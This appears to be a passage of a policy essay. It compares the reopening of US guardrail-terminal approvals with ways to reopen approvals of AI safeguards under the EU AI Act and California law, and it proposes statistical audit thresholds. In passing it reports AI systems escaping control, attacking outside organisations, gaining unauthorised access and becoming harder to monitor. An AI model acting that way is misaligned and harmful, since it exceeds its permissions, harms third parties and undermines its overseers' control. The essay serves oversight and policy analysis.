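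The appeals court threw out the verdict on 29 September 2017. A claim under the False Claims Act requires a material false statement, meaning one that could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing that its rules were broken, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material. Higginbotham (2017), in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al*, found that FHWA had done this. Harman had shown the agency the narrower channels and the other changes in January 2012. In June 2014, a month before the first trial, the agency stated that the ET-Plus had had "an unbroken chain of eligibility" since September 2005, and it kept paying even after the verdict.

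Harman argued that FHWA still did not know all the relevant facts because Trinity had concealed five failed crash tests. The court replied that those tests involved an experimental terminal that angled away from the road, which Trinity never sold or submitted for acceptance. Harman also pointed out that states had stopped buying the ET-Plus. The court answered that they stopped because of the verdict, so their decision could not be used to support it. Eleven states, including some that had suspended the ET-Plus, had filed a brief supporting Trinity.

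On damages, the court saw nothing in the record to support valuing the terminals as scrap. FHWA reimbursed the modified version at the same rate as the old one, which suggested that the government thought it had received what it paid for.

The ruling was about fraud and did not decide whether the ET-Plus was safe. The judges were willing to assume that its safety was debatable, but held that a jury could not overrule the government on whether the government had been cheated. They called the results of the retests and the measurements compelling. They also wrote that the review of real crashes "has not yet been completed and published", although AASHTO and FHWA had released it two years earlier. The mistake probably did not affect the outcome, since FHWA kept paying even after the review.

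The court thought FHWA's acceptance deserved particular weight because lives were at stake, which gave the agency a strong incentive to reject a bad product. The agency did have that incentive, but after accepting a device for years it also had a reason not to find fault with it. The court saw no evidence that FHWA was protecting itself, and Harman had offered none. The more serious problem is that FHWA had relied on Report 350 tests, so its continued approval, even if sincere, was poor evidence about the crashes those tests omit.

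The verdict was later reversed, but it had already prompted FHWA to ask for new crash tests. The agency made the request the day after the jury decided, having known about the narrower channels for more than two and a half years.

### Changes to the eligibility letters

The Federal Highway Administration began to tighten its process while Trinity was still fighting the verdict. *An open letter to all in the highway safety hardware and roadside*, which the agency issued on 18 May 2015, required the new crash tests only for significant modifications. For minor ones, the laboratory could instead state their likely effect. Applicants also had to disclose financial ties to the laboratory. New eligibility letters would state that eligibility "is not an approval, certification or endorsement".

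That November, the Federal Highway Administration's *Open Letter* (2015) announced that from 2016 any change to a Report 350 device would need MASH tests to get an eligibility letter. The agency could also use these letters to mention problems that came up in a test but didn't amount to a failure. A buyer might then learn of a problem like the crushed door in the last ET-Plus test, even though the device officially passed.

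Three weeks after the X-LITE memorandum, the Federal Highway Administration's *Open Letter* (2017) required the full set of MASH tests for every new letter. This ended the practice of waiving tests, as FHWA had done for both disputed terminals. But FHWA would no longer issue letters for modifications to MASH devices, leaving states and manufacturers to handle those between themselves. A manufacturer that narrowed a guide channel today would have to satisfy the states, many of which had struggled to notice such changes before. The Federal Highway Administration's *An open letter to all in the highway safety hardware and roadside* (2019) explains that FHWA later allowed letters for designs revised during testing if the applicant documented the revisions.

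The 2017 rule led FHWA to withdraw some letters. *Existing Roadside Safety Hardware Eligibility Letters Affected by May 26, 2017 Memorandum* (Griffith, 2018) lists three such letters, for two concrete-and-steel barrier designs from Manitoba and a warning lamp for roadworks. The applicants had not completed the full set of tests within a year. Griffith stressed that the withdrawals were not a judgment on how the devices would perform in a crash, and that states could keep using them. Nobody had reported a death involving these devices when FHWA withdrew their letters, although it kept the X-LITE's letter after seven deaths.

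The move to MASH did more than any of these letters to take the two terminals off the market. Once states required MASH for new installations, they stopped buying Report 350 models, and nobody had to prove that the ET-Plus or the X-LITE was defective. The remedy was slow because terminals already at the roadside stayed in place.

GAO made five recommendations in 2016, and FHWA had carried out two by 2018. It checked with 17 states that had reported no crash-test requirement or had not answered GAO's survey. Eight already had a written policy, and the other nine then supplied one. FHWA also set up a website to report progress towards MASH. The other three recommendations, on separating design from testing, third-party verification, and support for more research into how hardware performs on the road, were still open in April 2026, the latest date in GAO's record. Officials said that a final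 report was with the agency's leadership and that they planned no further such research, though some states were considering their own.

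## How the approval of an AI safeguard can be reopened

Most AI safeguards have no eligibility letter that an agency could withdraw. The approval is the developer's own decision to release the model, and the developer can reverse it at any time. In December 2026 the European Commission can also intervene if the model is on the EU market. California has passed two laws on outside checkers, but neither lets the state overrule a developer. An emergency shutdown power for the state is still only a proposal.

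### What developers promise to reassess

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit the risks of their models. A sample framework from METR (2025), an independent group that evaluates AI models, calls for reassessing the framework "at least annually or upon material changes". That wording fits a new model better than a newly discovered failure in an existing safeguard. The X-LITE had not changed when people began to die in crashes with it, and a filter may likewise be unchanged when someone finds a way past it.

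The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering such a case. Companies that sign it must submit a safety report on each model before release and keep it "updated as risks evolve", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They may also have to reassess their frameworks after near misses. But the company judges whether the risk has changed, and neither text specifies how many failures are too many. FHWA didn't specify this either when it reserved the right to withdraw its acceptance of the X-LITE.

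These promises have some legal force in California. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that promised to reassess a safeguard after an incident and then didn't could therefore break state law. This also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

Developers sometimes act on evidence from use. For example, OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days of release, after users complained of dangerous advice about medication that the model's training should have prevented. No regulator ordered the withdrawal. OpenAI acted quickly partly because it could go back to the previous version, and partly because the complaints were public. A developer that learns of a subtle failure from its own logs faces much less pressure to act.

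### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, acting through its AI Office. Breaking those rules can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Three articles of the Act set out how the Commission can investigate a model and what it can then demand:

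1. It can ask the provider for documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
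3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.

Article 93 sets a stricter condition for requesting measures to reduce a risk than for requesting a withdrawal or recall, even though those measures are the milder remedy. The Commission can request them only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can request a withdrawal or recall whenever doing so is "necessary and appropriate". A provider facing a recall would probably argue, with some justification, that the Commission should have evaluated the model first.

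If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the article also lets the Commission make that commitment binding and close the matter. A promise to repair a filter and retest it by a certain date would then be enforceable, unlike the improvements that the four chatbot companies said they made after GAO's covert test.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, so people outside the developer can report a failure. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the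 United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. The requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews's reporting, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

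The Commission has since asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question comes closest to reopening an approval, because a company that changed nothing would have to defend that choice. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

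Information requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

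The AI Office's capacity may be a serious limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is also one of the groups behind the open letter, so the report and the letter are not independent sources of concern.

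It is also unclear whether the Act covers some incidents, such as a model escaping from a test (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). This uncertainty matters less when a filter fails in a chatbot already on sale.

### California's two laws and its proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for choosing them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and under the law no developer has to hire a verifier to release a model.

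Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the agency must develop procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports, but the text provides no such procedure for a model. A developer may pay the verifier that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also state that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any model, much as FHWA now says in its letters that eligibility is not an approval.

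Under an earlier draft, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813*, private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified models and decertified those that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification and could have lost this protection if a safeguard failed. But the presumption could also have protected a developer whose model had passed the wrong tests. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

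AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. From 1 January 2029 they must register, and they may not audit a company if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. These rules should make audits more trustworthy, but they do not specify what happens when an auditor finds a failing safeguard.

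The November proposals address that gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

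None of this is law. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Newsom vetoed a bill requiring a "kill switch" in 2024, then revived the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

For an ordinary failure, continued outside testing would probably matter more than the power to shut a model down. Officials would rarely want to switch off a whole model because one filter is weak, since that would interrupt every legitimate user. Repeated testing could reveal the weak filter much earlier.

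### A trigger rule set in advance

The EU and California texts do not specify how much evidence should be needed to reopen an approval. A numerical rule could set the amount before anyone knows the result. The numbers in this example are invented.

A developer claims that its safeguard fails in at most 1 of every 10,000 harmful attempts. An auditor makes 30,000 new attempts and finds 9 failures. If the claim is true, the expected number is at most 3.

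If failures are rare and independent, the chance of finding *k* or more when *μ* are expected is approximately:

1 − e^(−*μ*) × [1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2! + … + *μ*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!]

With *μ* = 3 and *k* = 9, this comes to about 0.4 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation for the nine failures. If the developer and the auditor had agreed to open a review at nine or more failures, the review opens. The probability that the developer's claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was before the audit, so the 0.4 per cent should not be read as that probability.

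Agreeing on the threshold beforehand matters because anyone who already knows there were nine failures can set it at five or ten to get the answer they want. FHWA invited suspicion of this kind when it defined "serious injury" only after the last ET-Plus test.

A lower threshold catches more bad safeguards but also opens more needless reviews:

| Failures that open a review | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 2 in 10,000 | If it is 3 in 10,000 | If it is 5 in 10,000 |
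|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 71% | 95% | over 99% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 39% | 79% | 99% |
| 9 or more | 0.4% | 15% | 54% | 96% |

A threshold of nine favours the developer, because it would miss a safeguard with three times the claimed failure rate almost half the time. A threshold of five would catch nearly all such safeguards, but if the auditor repeated the exercise monthly, a safeguard that only just met its claim would have a 91 per cent chance of at least one needless review in a year.

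A larger audit improves both figures. With 100,000 attempts and a threshold of 20, the chance of a needless review is about 0.3 per cent, and the chance of catching a tripled failure rate is about 98 per cent. An audit of this size is affordable if a program can generate and grade the attempts, but much less so if experts have to judge each answer.

If the nine failures are variations of one trick, the count is weaker evidence, as with any linked tests, but the developer has still learned of a trick that attackers could use many times. Tennessee, similarly, could see that a rail had gone through a car without knowing the failure rate. A single failure should therefore also trigger a review if the auditor can repeat it and it could contribute to severe harm.

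### Who sets the threshold and what happens meanwhile

The developer should state the failure rate it claims, because it knows the safeguard best and chose to release it. But it should not decide how many failures trigger a review of that claim. A needless review costs the developer money, whereas a missed failure mostly harms other people, so even a developer acting in good faith could set the number too high. A public body, such as the AI Office or an agency with the powers that California has proposed, is better placed to weigh the expense of a review against the harm from a missed failure. It should set a lower threshold where the possible harm is greater, and publish the threshold before the audit.

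The public body would also have to stop developers from avoiding reviews by claiming very little. A company that claimed at most 1 failure in 100 would almost never fail an audit. A state baseline could rule out such weak claims for the most dangerous subjects, and publishing each company's claim would let buyers compare them.

The developer could keep the model running during a review, because a count of nine casts doubt on the claim without identifying what went wrong, and the failures may be minor. Meanwhile, it could apply a temporary measure to the affected subject, such as tightening the filter there, restricting the subject to users whose identity it has checked, or restoring an earlier version. If the failure could help someone cause mass casualties, the developer should block that use on the first day and debate the numbers afterwards.

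Temporary measures need a time limit, say 30 days, or they may become permanent without anyone having tested them. If the developer has not finished by then, it should have to ask the public body for an extension and explain the delay. A developer that believes the audit was faulty could use the same period to show that the attempts were unrealistic or the grading was wrong.

### A repaired safeguard is a new product

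To check a repair, the auditor needs new attempts that the developer has not seen. If the auditor only replayed the nine failed attempts, a filter that had learned to recognise just those nine would pass while still failing as often as before on everything else.

By the rule of three, 30,000 new attempts without a failure would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the original claim of a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If the repair had no effect and the true rate were still 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in those attempts would be about 1 in 8,000.

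A good repair can also fail this test. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 2 in 100,000, five times better than the claim, would pass without a failure only 55 per cent of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 77,500 attempts would protect the public equally well, and the good repair would pass about 93 per cent of the time. The developer would pay for more testing but would be less likely to have a good repair rejected by chance.

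The new test also has to cover what the old safeguard did well. Changing a filter can weaken it in another language or against another kind of request, and retraining a model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

A repair can also block legitimate use. Suppose that a model receives 1 million harmful attempts a year and 50 million legitimate requests on related subjects:

| | Old filter | Repaired filter |
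|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts that succeed | 300 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 50,000 | 150,000 |

The repair prevents 250 failures and causes 100,000 extra refusals, or 400 for each failure prevented. That trade may be worthwhile if the failures involve biological weapons. It looks much worse if they involve facts found in any library and the people refused are nurses and security engineers. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade with the stricter cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5.1. A review should report both rows, because a developer under pressure after an incident can easily improve the first by making the second worse.

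Repeating the full test after every small adjustment would be impractical and could delay urgent repairs. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should repeat their risk assessment before a "significant update" to a model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That leaves open what counts as significant, a question that also caused trouble when Trinity narrowed the channels of the ET-Plus.

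To help decide when a safeguard needs its full test again, a developer could run a smaller fixed test after every change and repeat the full one whenever the results shift by more than an agreed amount. A repair that follows a formal review should always get the full test, however small it looks, because the review has called the developer's earlier judgement about the safeguard into question.

### Copies that nobody can recall

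All of this assumes that the developer can replace the safeguard, which it cannot do in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. People who want the dangerous behaviour have the most reason to keep those copies.

Article 93 lets the Commission request the recall of a model, but it does not address copies already on other people's computers. The developer could stop offering the download, and companies that host the model for customers could switch to the repaired version. That would protect ordinary users but leave private copies unchanged. California's proposed shutdown power would presumably have the same limit.

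For downloadable models, most of the review therefore has to come before release. A developer could offer a model only as a hosted service for several months, audit it during that time, and release the weights only if it stays below the threshold. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copies, and it could miss attacks that are possible only on a downloaded model. But it would catch some weaknesses while the developer could still correct them.

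### Whether an outsider should have the final word

Developers have a good claim to run the review themselves. They hold the logs, understand how the layers of safeguards interact, and can change a filter within hours. An outside reviewer would have to learn the system first, possibly during an attack. SB 53 partly follows this reasoning. The Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. Developers also have a commercial reason to repair a safeguard quickly, since they can lose customers after a public failure.

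The process is weakest when the failure is not public or when the repair would make the product worse. The people who approved the safeguard may then have to decide whether they did so too readily. Becerra objected that "the companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him along with several supporters of mandatory review.

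The guardrail record supports their argument for mandatory outside review better than the slogan does. FHWA asked for new tests of the ET-Plus only after a jury had ruled against Trinity. An organisation that has accepted a product may need someone else to make it re-examine that product. Mandatory review would also apply to every company, so a developer that looked hard for failures would not be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. An outsider that tested several models in the same way could tell whether one safeguard was unusually weak, a comparison that was missing from most of the dispute over guardrails.

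BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues that legislators should first establish where independent verification is necessary. It warns that designating verifiers while the field is immature could favour particular methods. This is a fair objection to certifying whole models as safe, because nobody knows how to do that well, but it is a weaker objection to checking a specific claim the developer has made. An outside reviewer that relies on developers for its fees may also be reluctant to reopen an approval.

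The Trump administration objects to strong regulation of any kind. Kuang describes the president as "all-in on speeding up AI development" because of competition with China, and says he dismisses calls for a slowdown as a conspiracy. There is a serious argument for this position. Compulsory reviews would take time, and foreign competitors might not face them. If an American model were suspended or became too restrictive, some users would move to foreign ones, including downloadable models whose safeguards nobody can repair. The country could then have a weaker industry and no less misuse. Rules written in 2026 might also be a poor fit for the models of 2028. Singer and colleagues, who favour oversight, warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies.

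That argument is strong against a system in which every model needs a government licence before release, but weaker against a review that begins only after an audit has found too many failures. Such a review delays no release and is a small burden if the developer's claim is true. The victims of an attack are also no better off because a foreign model might have helped the attacker just as well. Singer and colleagues also warn that waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to serious risks.

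The developer could reasonably choose and install the repair, while an outsider decides whether the new test is good enough to close the review. The outsider's authority could at first cover only the few subjects where a single failure might kill many people, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. For most other failures, a published claim, a regular audit and the developer's own review may be enough, at least until it is clearer how often the threshold is crossed.
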